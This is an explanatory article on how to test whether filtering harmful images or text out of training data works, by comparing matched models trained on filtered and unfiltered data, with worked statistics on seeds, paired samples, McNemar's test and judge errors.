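# Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data to test whether a pre-training mitigation works

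## What is compared, and why

Developers train image and language models on large collections of pictures and text, much of it from the internet. Some of that material is pornographic, violent, hateful or under copyright, and a model trained on it can produce similar material. One remedy, called a pre-training mitigation, is to change the data before training by removing unwanted examples, giving some examples more weight than others, or deleting duplicates. Developers can test whether the change worked by training two models in the same way, one on the original data and one on the changed data, and comparing what they produce.

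OpenAI reported such a comparison in a 2022 post on DALL·E 2, its text-to-image system. The company had removed violent and sexual images from a training set of hundreds of millions of captioned images. As a check, it trained two models of GLIDE, its earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. Both used the same hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the network. OpenAI found that the filtered model "generally" produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it.

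That is nearly all OpenAI published about its result on harmful content. It did not report a rate for either model, the number of prompts, or how it decided whether an image was explicit. According to a slightly more concrete caption in the post, quoted in the blog article *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (2022), the filtered model "almost never produces images of guns" for the prompt "military protest". The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* reported that the filtered model generated "significantly less" harmful content, which is more than OpenAI had claimed.

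OpenAI tested GLIDE, a predecessor of the model that the public would use. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the design behind DALL·E 2, which combines a modified GLIDE with another network that turns a caption into a numerical summary of an image. Comparing the same pair of models also showed that the filtering had made a gender bias worse, and OpenAI made the same kind of comparison again to test the removal of duplicates.

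### How training data shapes a model

GLIDE is a diffusion model, and Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, set out how such a model learns. The training program takes a picture from the dataset and adds random noise to it. The network receives the noisy picture $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the caption $c$, and has to predict the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error small:

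$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the network predicts. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image appears that fits the caption.

This objective applies equally to a landscape and a photograph of a killing. Each picture counts toward the average, so the network is trained to draw whatever the dataset contains, roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. Language models are trained to predict text instead, but the consequence is the same. A model whose training corpus includes toxic documents will learn some of the structure of toxic language "by design of the objective", as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) puts it. One automatic scoring tool gave 4.3% of the training documents of GPT-2, an early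 language model from OpenAI, a toxicity score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Filters, thresholds, precision and recall

A filter is the classifier or rule a developer uses to choose which training examples to remove. Typically it scores each example by how likely it is to be unwanted, and the developer removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. The filter's precision is the share of removed examples that are unwanted. Its recall is the share of unwanted examples that it removes, and its false-negative rate is the share that it leaves in the training data.

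A filter with a lower threshold removes more of the unwanted material but also more harmless material. The filtering experiments in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used low thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on a toxicity probability.

Filters can have low precision in practice. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) built a text filter at the company Cohere and had people label a selection of its decisions. They found that 9.43% of the documents the filter marked for removal were harmful, compared with 0.66% of those it marked to keep. Even that lower rate can leave many harmful documents in the data, because the filter keeps far more documents than it removes. Suppose that such a filter removes 100 documents out of 1,000. About 9 of the 100 removed documents and 6 of the 900 kept documents would be harmful,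 so recall would be only about 60%.

When filtering training data for DALL·E 2, OpenAI prioritised recall over precision. It wrote a specification of each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, trained a classifier on them, and then looked for images that would improve the classifier most. To reduce false positives, it set the threshold for nearly 100% recall and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. Because this procedure does not find images that the classifier misses, OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different splits of the labelled data, noted which known positives they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar images.

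OpenAI preferred removing too much data to removing too little because, it argued, teaching a model something it lacks is much easier than making it forget something it has already learned. A developer can add missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

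The filtered GLIDE model was trained without the violent and sexual pictures, but also without a larger number of innocent ones, so any difference between the two models is the effect of the filter as OpenAI ran it, including its mistakes. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company made its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery less selective for the next model, which gave it more training data, and added narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery.

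### The unsafe rate and the effect of the filter

"Generally less" needs a number before anyone can check it. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, a controlled study of unsafe training images, supply the definition. Let $G$ be a judge, that is, a classifier, model or person that looks at an output and returns 1 if it contains the unwanted content and 0 if it does not. Let $\pi$ be a distribution of prompts. The unsafe rate of a model $M$ is the probability that the judge flags a sample, where a sample is one output for one prompt:

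$$q_G(M;\pi) = \Pr_{t\sim\pi,\; y\sim M(\cdot\mid t)}\left[G(y)=1\right]$$

In practice the tester draws a prompt $t$, lets the model produce an output $y$, passes $y$ to the judge, and repeats this many times; the share of flagged samples is the estimate. With $M_u$ for the unfiltered model and $M_f$ for the filtered one, the effect of the filter is the difference between their rates:

$$\Delta_G(\pi) = q_G(M_u;\pi) - q_G(M_f;\pi)$$

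If the judge flags 200 of 1,000 samples from the unfiltered model and 140 of 1,000 from the filtered model, the effect is 6 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

The notation includes both the judge and the prompts because changing either can change the result. A model's unsafe rate is defined only for a given judge and given prompts, and so is the effect of a filter. In this notation, OpenAI's 2022 finding is that $\Delta$ was greater than zero on requests for explicit and graphic content, using a judge that OpenAI did not describe. Friedrich and colleagues also average over the randomness of training, since two runs on identical data do not give identical models.

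### Why the filtered model alone is not enough

A low unsafe rate in the filtered model is not enough to show that the filter worked. If a judge flags ten of 1,000 samples from that model, a good filter is only one of several possible causes of the 1% rate. This is the reason to train an unfiltered model for comparison, even though it costs as much to train as the filtered one and the developer may not intend to release it.

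The test prompts may be too mild to show whether a filter worked. Friedrich and colleagues trained versions of one image model on datasets whose share of unsafe pictures ranged from zero to almost a tenth, and on safe prompts every version produced about 1% unsafe images. On those prompts, a filter that removed nothing would look as good as one that removed every unsafe picture. Testing the unfiltered model reveals the problem, because its rate is also about 1%.

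A low rate can also mean that the judge fails to detect the content being tested for. While preparing DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a classifier to detect sexually suggestive images among the system's outputs. The baseline version caught 73.5% of such images in one test set, but only one of 64 (1.6%) in another, where many images had the offensive part confined to a small area. Better training data and the use of three crops of each image instead of one raised the second figure to 78.1%. With the baseline version as the judge, a tester would have measured a rate near zero for images of that sort from almost any model. A high rate in the unfiltered model is evidence that the judge can detect at least some of what the tester is looking for.

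A filtered model may also fail to draw something because it is bad at drawing in general. Nichol and colleagues observed that a GLIDE model trained on filtered data made poorer pictures of an orange triangle and of the recycling symbol than a model of the same size trained on their full dataset. No filter had targeted either symbol, and they attributed the weakness to the smaller amount of data. A model like that may fail to draw a rifle for the same reason. Comparing it with an unfiltered model of the same size and with the same amount of training rules out size and training time as explanations. But the filter can itself weaken the model by shrinking the dataset, so the tester also has to try harmless prompts on both models.

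### Earlier checks without a matched pair

The first release of GLIDE shows what a careful team can learn from a filtered model, mostly without comparing it to an unfiltered one. Nichol and colleagues did not release their main model, which had 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but they published a smaller one with 300 million, GLIDE (filtered). For its training data, they gathered several hundred million images from the internet, then removed pictures of people and a number of violent images. They also trained a hate-symbol filter on the swastika and the Confederate flag. They tuned each filter to miss less than 1% of its target on labelled data. When they checked a separate batch of 1,024 images by eye, they found no pictures of people that the filter had missed.

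That last check is good, but zero misses in about a thousand images is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.3%. At that rate, almost 300,000 pictures of people could remain in every 100 million images the filter kept. The violence filter also missed nothing in a batch of 1,024, but this is weaker evidence if violent images are rare, because the batch may have contained only a few.

The team then tested the model with adversarial prompts. None produced a recognizable image of a human, so the team inferred that the filter's false-negative rate was low enough. The inference is plausible, especially given the direct check of the filter, but the failed prompts alone are not enough to support it. A model of 300 million parameters that struggles to draw a recycling symbol might struggle to draw faces whatever data it was trained on.

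In their next experiment, Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE (filtered) with an image model already available to the public, steering both with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, and a program can use its scores to steer a diffusion model towards the caption while the picture forms. With this steering, GLIDE (filtered) produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery, and the public image model produced pictures of about the same quality. The comparison was sensible before a release because it bears on whether the new weights would add to what anyone could already do. It does not measure the effect of the filter, because the two image models differed in much more than the filtering of their data.

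The team did have a model close to the missing counterpart, GLIDE (small). It had the same number of parameters (300 million) and the same hyperparameters as GLIDE (filtered). But the team trained it on the dataset used for the first DALL·E, which was largely separate from the new collection, so the two models differed in image source as well as filtering. The team compared them on image quality and on how well they combined unusual concepts, but reported no comparison of harmful content.

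Comparisons between released products have a similar weakness. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compares versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5, trained on unfiltered data, consistently generated substantial numbers of unsafe images. Version 2.1, trained on filtered data, produced less sexual content in response to explicit prompts, though still some. This is consistent with the filter working, but successive releases can differ in more than their data. The training details of a later version, SD-XL, are undisclosed, so the researchers could only speculate about why it was safer. Friedrich and colleagues name proprietary datasets and varying set-ups as the two obstacles to tying outputs to training data in such work.

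For text, a more complete version of the experiment predates OpenAI's post. Ngo and colleagues trained models of 355 million parameters on unfiltered data, on data without documents that contained words from a blocklist, and on data that had also passed through their own filter. They drew 5,000 samples from each model, using prompts from a public collection, and scored the samples with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater that their filter did not use. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data had consistently lower maximum toxicity. This result is not an unsafe rate, because maximum toxicity measures how bad the worst outputs are rather than how common they are. But the same rater scored every model, and the unfiltered model provided a baseline for how much toxicity the prompts could elicit.

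## Building two models that differ only in their data

A matched pair is two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Comparing them is a form of ablation, in which researchers remove one component, in this case some of the training data, and attribute any resulting change to its removal. That attribution is valid only if nothing else changed. This is hard to arrange because filtering also shrinks the dataset, and the developer has to decide how to handle the difference in size.

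### Filling the gap

Suppose a corpus holds 100 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words a language model trains on) and a filter removes 8% of them. The unfiltered model trains once on all 100 billion, while the filtered model has 92 billion available.

The simplest choice is to train the filtered model once on those 92 billion tokens. Both models then train on every remaining document exactly once. But the filtered model gets 8% less training, which is likely to make it slightly worse at everything, including whatever the filter was meant to remove. A tester would attribute to the filter an effect that comes partly from the shorter training.

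The developer can instead keep training the filtered model until it has also processed 100 billion tokens. A full pass through a dataset is an epoch, so this model trains for about 1.09 epochs and processes 8 billion tokens twice. Both models then get the same amount of training, but the filtered model trains on less varied text. An 8% filter causes only slight repetition, but if a filter removed half the corpus, every remaining document would appear twice.

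Drawing replacements from a larger pool avoids the repetition. To have 100 billion tokens left after an 8% cut, the developer needs about 108.7 billion to start with. Both models then train once on 100 billion distinct tokens, but 8 billion of the filtered model's tokens are new text that the unfiltered model never had, so the datasets differ in the added text as well as the removed text. This extra difference should matter little if the new text is a random draw from the same source and has passed the same filter.

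| What fills the gap | Tokens processed (billions) | Distinct tokens (billions) | Tokens used twice (billions) | Tokens new to the filtered model (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats | 100 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| Replacements | 100 | 100 | 0 | 8 |

All of these choices change the mixture of topics. A topic that made up 5% of the original corpus makes up about 5.4% after filtering if the filter removed none of it.

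Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data of models at the AI company Anthropic. They drew on a larger initial pool so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology and trained their filtered models for slightly more than one epoch to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. In the last stage of training, they also added replacement documents that contained suspicious biological terms but that a second classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

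Two datasets with the same number of documents can contain different amounts of text. The simpler filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removes any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, and long documents are more likely to contain two. Removing 8% of documents may therefore remove more than 8% of tokens, so matching the datasets by token count is safer. This is hardly a problem for image models, since each picture is one example.

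### Holding everything else fixed

The architecture is the easiest thing to keep the same, because both models can use one configuration file. The training schedule takes more thought. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, usually rises at the start of training and falls towards the end. If the developer plans a schedule for 100 billion tokens but stops the filtered model at 92 billion, that model misses the end of the schedule, when the adjustments are smallest. Shortening the schedule to fit gives the two models different learning rates at almost every step. For a related reason, a half-finished filtered model is a poor match for a finished unfiltered one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 corpora. When they fitted curves to the models' prediction error, they used only fully trained models, because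 the schedule affects the results of unfinished ones.

Both models also need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a body of text, giving frequent words their own tokens. If they built a new one from the filtered corpus, it might split the name of a virus into more tokens, and the filtered model would handle the name differently for a reason unrelated to what it learned about the virus.

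An image model also has a text encoder, a network that turns the caption into numbers. Developers often take this part ready-made from another organisation, which trained it on other data. Using the same encoder in both models makes the comparison fair, but if that encoder learned from unfiltered captions, the comparison measures only the effect of filtering the image generator's data. The encoder still carries some information about the unwanted subject. Nichol and colleagues saw something similar when they steered GLIDE (filtered) with an unfiltered CLIP model and it produced hateful imagery.

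The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the network's starting parameters and the order of the data. With the same seed, both models start from the same parameters, but the order of the data will still differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a study of repeated training runs, explains that its training software shuffles the documents and then packs them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. Removing documents has much the same effect even if the seed stays the same, since the first missing document shifts all the text after it. With images, a developer can match the two datasets more closely by shuffling once and putting a replacement in the position of each removed image. Using the same seed takes no extra effort and is worthwhile, but chance still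 affects the comparison.

### Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0: an unmatched pair

Researchers often treat Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 as though they were an unfiltered and a filtered version of the same model. Version 2.0 came out in November 2022, after its developers had filtered its training images for adult content. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave both versions 4,703 prompts from a public collection meant to elicit inappropriate images. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 (16.9% of the prompts) and 417 from version 2.0 (8.9%).

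Chance in sampling the images could move that eight-point difference by only about 1.3 points either way, so the two models do differ. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the filter.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* lists several other changes. The company trained the new models with a "brand new text encoder", OpenCLIP, which the dataset group LAION had developed. The new models could produce images at 768 by 768 pixels as well as 512 by 512. A team at Stability AI selected the training images from LAION's five-billion-image collection for aesthetic quality, and the developers then applied LAION's adult-content filter. Microsoft's model card for one member of the 2.0 family gives the filter's threshold as an "unsafe" score of 0.1 and describes it as conservative. A threshold that low probably removed many harmless pictures too.

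The text encoder is the most serious difference. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a change that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* calls the most relevant in the release. If OpenCLIP gives a weaker signal for the names and phrases that led version 1.4 to produce nude pictures, version 2.0 will produce fewer of them whatever its training images contained. If OpenCLIP instead conveys captions more faithfully, the model would follow suggestive prompts more closely, and the filter would have reduced nudity by more than the two counts suggest.

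Some evidence suggests that more changed than the amount of adult content. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version also made it harder to generate pictures of celebrities, which an adult-content filter does not target. Perhaps the filter removed many harmless celebrity photographs by mistake, or perhaps the new encoder had learned fewer of their names. Comparing the two released models cannot show which explanation is right. Someone would have to train version 2.0 again with its new encoder, resolutions and image selection but without the adult-content filter. Gandikota and colleagues say that training version 2.0 took 150,000 hours of computation on graphics processors, and that needing so much computation makes it hard to connect particular changes in the data to what a model can do.

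Some conclusions don't require a matched pair of models. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) notes that version 2.1 still produces nudity and infers that "simple dataset filtering is insufficient" for erasing such concepts completely. The nude images show that this filter, as its developers ran it, did not prevent all nudity, but they are not evidence about filtering in general, especially since version 2.1 had a looser filter than version 2.0. The size of the filter's effect also remains unknown for both versions, and a developer needs to know it to decide whether filtering is worthwhile.

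### Control arms

Comparing two models, even well-matched ones, doesn't show why filtering changed the output. A researcher can narrow down the possible reasons by training more models on other versions of the data. Each version in the experiment is called an arm, and the extra ones are called control arms.

The most useful control is a model whose developer removed the same amount of data at random and filled the gap in the same way. Suppose that 1 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the made-up corpus are harmful, and that the filter removes 0.9 billion of them along with 7.1 billion harmless ones. Removing 8 billion tokens at random would take out only about 0.08 billion harmful ones, and harmful text would still make up 1% of the rest. If the random-removal model has the same unsafe rate as the unfiltered model, a lower rate in the filtered model can't be explained by the smaller dataset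 or by the repeats or replacements that made up for it. Nichol and colleagues attributed the filtered GLIDE model's poor drawings of triangles and recycling symbols to a shortage of data, and a random-removal model could have tested that directly.

It would not, however, account for the filter's tendency to remove harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. In the example, almost nine tenths of the text that the filter removed was harmless. A model trained without that text may fail at questions about biological weapons because its training data contained too little biology for it to interpret them. To check for this, a researcher can train a model on data that keeps the harmful examples but leaves out the related harmless ones. If this model's score on the weapons questions falls as far as the filtered model's, removing the harmful examples was not what lowered the filtered model's score.

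The filters in *Deep Ignorance* could be used to build such a control arm. O'Brien and colleagues made a blocklist of 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On one of their test sets, which included ordinary web documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. In the data for the last stage of training, it flagged 9.36% of documents, and a second filter, a classifier, cleared nearly half of these. The control arm could remove the cleared documents and keep the rest of the data.

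O'Brien and colleagues list no model of this kind among those they released, and none with documents removed at random, but two of their models allow a similar comparison. For one, they removed every document that the blocklist flagged, and for the other, only the flagged documents that the second classifier also judged unwanted. On tests of dangerous biology, the two models' average scores were within a point of each other and well below the unfiltered model's. This suggests that removing the harmless biology had little further effect on the scores, but the evidence is indirect because the unwanted documents were removed for both models.

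A researcher can also train filtered models at several thresholds. If the filter works by removing harmful examples, a stricter threshold should lower the unsafe rate further, at least until few harmful examples are left. If a score rises and falls irregularly as the filter becomes stricter, the variation is probably noise. Chen and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where their filter seemed to hurt at some thresholds and help at others. O'Brien and colleagues made one of their filters more lenient by raising the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5. That filter removed 0.94% of documents from the main stage of training, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone.

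Testing several filter thresholds cannot replace the random-removal control. A stricter filter removes more data of every sort, so unless the developer replaces what was removed, the shrinking dataset could also explain a steady fall in the unsafe rate. Friedrich and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the share of unsafe pictures directly.

Training the models for this comparison takes a lot of computation, and filtering the data adds very little. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their most compute-intensive filter added 0.83% to the computation for one model, while each control arm adds another full training run.

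### Variation between training runs

Because the seed affects the finished model, a filtered and an unfiltered model will differ somewhat even if the filter did nothing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, describes how easily researchers overlook this. The team had been comparing training recipes using single runs, which assumes that a repeat run would give the same score. When they changed only the seed, the scores moved about twice as much as the usual error bar allows for. That error bar covers the chance involved in testing one finished model, but not the variation between training runs.

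Testing a model on more prompts, or drawing more samples from it, gives a more precise figure for that one model. It does not reduce the variation between models. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the unsafe rate from one seed to another, $q$ the approximate unsafe rate, $n$ the number of samples from each model and $k$ the number of seeds in each arm. If both arms vary to the same degree and the runs are independent, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

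$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}\right)$$

A larger $n$ shrinks only the second term in the brackets. A larger $k$ shrinks both.

Some good measurements of $\sigma$ exist for language models, but they concern scores on multiple-choice and similar tests, and an unsafe rate could vary more or less than these do. Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their largest models, with a billion parameters, on three seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with about 10,000 questions, and 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100. These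 figures may be too low here, because all ten models were trained on the data in the same order.

Madaan and colleagues observe that the variation between seeds is generally well below the usual 95% confidence interval, which seems to contradict the fine-tuning study. Part of the disagreement arises because their interval extends about two standard errors to each side, while their figure for seeds is a single standard deviation. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the interval extends 1.07 points to each side, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.55. The standard deviation between seeds was larger, at 0.87. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds was smaller than the standard error. Since either kind of error can be larger, a tester has to measure both.

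The less favourable figure for $\sigma$ is 2 points. At that value and an unsafe rate of around 20%, the rates of one filtered and one unfiltered model, with 1,000 samples from each, have to differ by about 6.6 points to fall outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time. Drawing 100,000 samples from each model lowers this threshold only to 5.6 points. Training five models per arm and drawing 1,000 samples from each lowers it to 2.9 points, with a twentieth as many samples per arm. If $\sigma$ is only half a point, a single pair with plenty of samples can detect a difference of about 1.4 points.

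A single pair of models gives no estimate of $\sigma$, and three seeds per arm give only a rough one. With a true $\sigma$ of 2 points and unlimited samples, the smallest difference a tester could establish with six models is 3.2 points if they know $\sigma$ in advance, and about 4.5 points if they have to estimate it from those models.

Chen and colleagues report that filtering lowered accuracy on their weapons questions by 2.9 points, with a margin of ±0.4 on each model's score, but they do not say whether the margin covers differences between seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds, $\sigma$, is half a point, the fall is about twice the size needed to establish an effect from a single pair of models, but if $\sigma$ is 2 points, the fall is too small to establish one that way.

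Training more filtered models at other thresholds is of limited help if all of them are compared with the same unfiltered model. If that model is an unusually good run, every filtered model will look worse. *Deep Ignorance* compares several kinds of filtered models with one unfiltered baseline. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47.1% and the filtered ones between 47.3% and 54.1%. Removing text about viruses seems unlikely to improve this skill by up to seven points. The replacement documents may have helped, or some runs may have turned out better by chance. A developer who can train four models and mainly wants to know whether the filter works may learn more from two pairs, each with one filtered and one unfiltered model, than from one unfiltered model and three filtered at different thresholds.

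Occasionally a training run goes badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found training largely stable. But two of the ten models at the largest size had sudden jumps in training error and ended with accuracy well below the others. If one run in five went wrong like this, more than a third of all pairs would include at least one bad model. A bad run on filtered data could make the filter look successful, and a bad run on unfiltered data could hide the effect of a filter that worked. Such runs are hard to spot early enough to save the expense of finishing them. Statistics of the networks' parameters predicted which models would end up worse, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

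A more sensitive measurement can reduce the number of seeds an experiment needs. Madaan and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The average score was about 7 times the standard deviation between seeds when they counted only right and wrong answers, and 124 times when they used the probabilities the models gave to the correct answers. But a lower standard deviation doesn't help if the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models shrinks along with it. Magnusson and colleagues therefore compare the variation between seeds with the differences between corpora, and find that a probability score reduces the variation or widens the differences on many tasks. The equivalent for an unsafe rate is to record the judge's score for how likely each sample is to be unsafe, instead of a yes or no.

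Averages over many prompts are also steadier than results on any one prompt. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much models with different seeds agreed in their answers to the same questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was about 0.5, even though the models had similar overall accuracy. Image models may behave differently, but this result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's "military protest" prompt, for which the filtered GLIDE model almost never drew guns. Two unfiltered models with different seeds might also have differed on that prompt, and OpenAI described only one unfiltered model.

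## Drawing and scoring the samples

The choice of prompts, the way the tester draws the samples, and the judge's mistakes can each distort the comparison, even if the two models are closely matched.

### Groups of prompts

The prompts should fall into three groups. Ordinary prompts, such as "a street market in the rain", show what a model produces for people who want nothing harmful. Borderline prompts, such as OpenAI's "military protest", name a subject often associated with violence but don't ask for violence. Direct requests ask for the unwanted content.

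The tester should report an unsafe rate for each group of prompts, because an overall average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the unfiltered model's unsafe rates are 1% on ordinary prompts, 10% on borderline prompts and 60% on direct requests, while the filtered model's are 1%, 5% and 20%. If 80% of the prompts are ordinary, 15% borderline and 5% direct, filtering lowers the average from 5.3% to about 2.6%. With the same models but a mix of 10% ordinary, 30% borderline and 60% direct, the average falls from 39.1% to 13.6%.

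Rates also vary with the kind of harm. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), human raters found problematic violence in 89.2% of images from gore prompts, but problematic self-harm content in only 34.5% of images from self-harm prompts. Problematic violence appeared in 71.9% of the images from self-harm prompts, so a judge that looked only for self-harm would have missed much of the problematic content.

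For text, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reported its prompt groups separately as early as 2021. Researchers at DeepMind trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and trained the same design on three filtered versions of C4, using 300,000 training steps for each model. The filters used Perspective, the automatic toxicity rater, and kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. The researchers then sampled 25 continuations of every prompt from each model and counted how many prompts had at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

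| Training data | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |

The strictest filter cut the figure to a quarter when there was no prompt, but only to about half on toxic prompts. These percentages are much higher than the unsafe rates per continuation because each prompt gave the model 25 chances to produce an unsafe continuation. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally likely to lead to one, an unsafe rate of 2.3% per continuation would produce the 44%.

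### Paired samples

Both models should get the same prompts and the same decoding settings, which control how a program turns a model's predictions into an output. For a language model, these settings include how freely the program picks unlikely words and the maximum output length. For a diffusion model, they include the number of denoising steps and how strongly the program steers the picture towards the prompt.

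These settings can change the size of the apparent effect. The figures in the table come from continuations of 20 tokens, which sometimes broke off mid-word, leaving a fragment that looked like a swear word. When the DeepMind team allowed up to 100 tokens and cut each continuation at the end of a sentence, the figures for non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 37% for the unfiltered model and from 17% to 4% for the most strictly filtered one, so the ratio between the two models rose from less than three to about nine.

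With diffusion models, the tester can also give both models the same starting noise. The noise influences the layout of the picture, so two similar models that start from the same noise and caption will often draw similar scenes. If the program adds fresh noise at later steps, the tester should match that too. Using the same seed for two language models helps less, because the texts diverge once one word differs, so most of the benefit comes from using the same prompts.

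Pairing reduces random error because some prompts are likely to produce unsafe samples from either model and others from neither. Take the earlier invented example, in which the judge flagged 200 of 1,000 samples from the unfiltered model and 140 of 1,000 from the filtered one, and suppose that both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, once each:

| | Filtered model unsafe | Filtered model safe |
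|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered model unsafe** | 120 | 80 |
| **Unfiltered model safe** | 20 | 780 |

If the prompts made no difference, both models would produce an unsafe sample on only about 28 prompts. They did so on 120, which means that much of the variation comes from the prompts and cancels out in the comparison. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the unfiltered model's sample is unsafe, $c$ the number on which only the filtered model's is, and $n$ the number of prompts. The estimated effect is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

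$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the effect is 6 percentage points and the standard error is 0.98 points. If the tester had used a different set of 1,000 prompts for each model, the standard error would have been 1.67 points, and reducing it to 0.98 would have taken almost three times as many samples.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If filtering made no difference, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

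$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. An 80–20 split gives 36, which leaves little doubt that the two models differ on prompts like these. The test does not account for variation between training runs.

When the models disagree on only a few prompts, the conclusion can depend on which version of the test is used. If nine disagreements go one way and two go the other, the exact version, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, gives a p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if filtering had no effect) of 0.065. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.039. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions and favours mid-p over the exact version, which is too cautious. A tester should choose the version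 before seeing the results, since here only the mid-p value falls below the usual limit of 0.05.

McNemar's test also assumes one sample from each model per prompt. If the tester draws several, samples from the same prompt are not independent, so the tester should calculate each model's share of unsafe samples for each prompt, then compare the two models' shares across prompts.

### How judge errors change the rates

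Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of unsafe samples that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of safe samples that it flags by mistake. If the true unsafe rate is $q$, the rate that the tester observes is, on average,

$$p = s\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.01, and that filtering lowers the true unsafe rate from 4% to 0.5%. The judge flags $0.8 \times 4\% + 0.01 \times 96\%$, or about 4.2%, of the unfiltered model's samples. For the filtered model, it flags $0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.01 \times 99.5\%$, or about 1.4%. The measured rate therefore falls about threefold, although the true rate falls eightfold. Even a filtered model that never produced an unsafe sample would have a measured unsafe rate of 1%.

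Scoring errors distort the difference between the rates less than their ratio. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the observed difference is $(s-f)$ times the true one, in this case 2.8 points instead of 3.5.

If the tester knows $s$ and $f$, solving the formula for $q$ gives a corrected rate:

$$q = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two error rates from samples that people have also labelled, and they give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test samples and the labelled ones. They point out that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. With the numbers above, the bias changes direction at a true rate of 4.8%.

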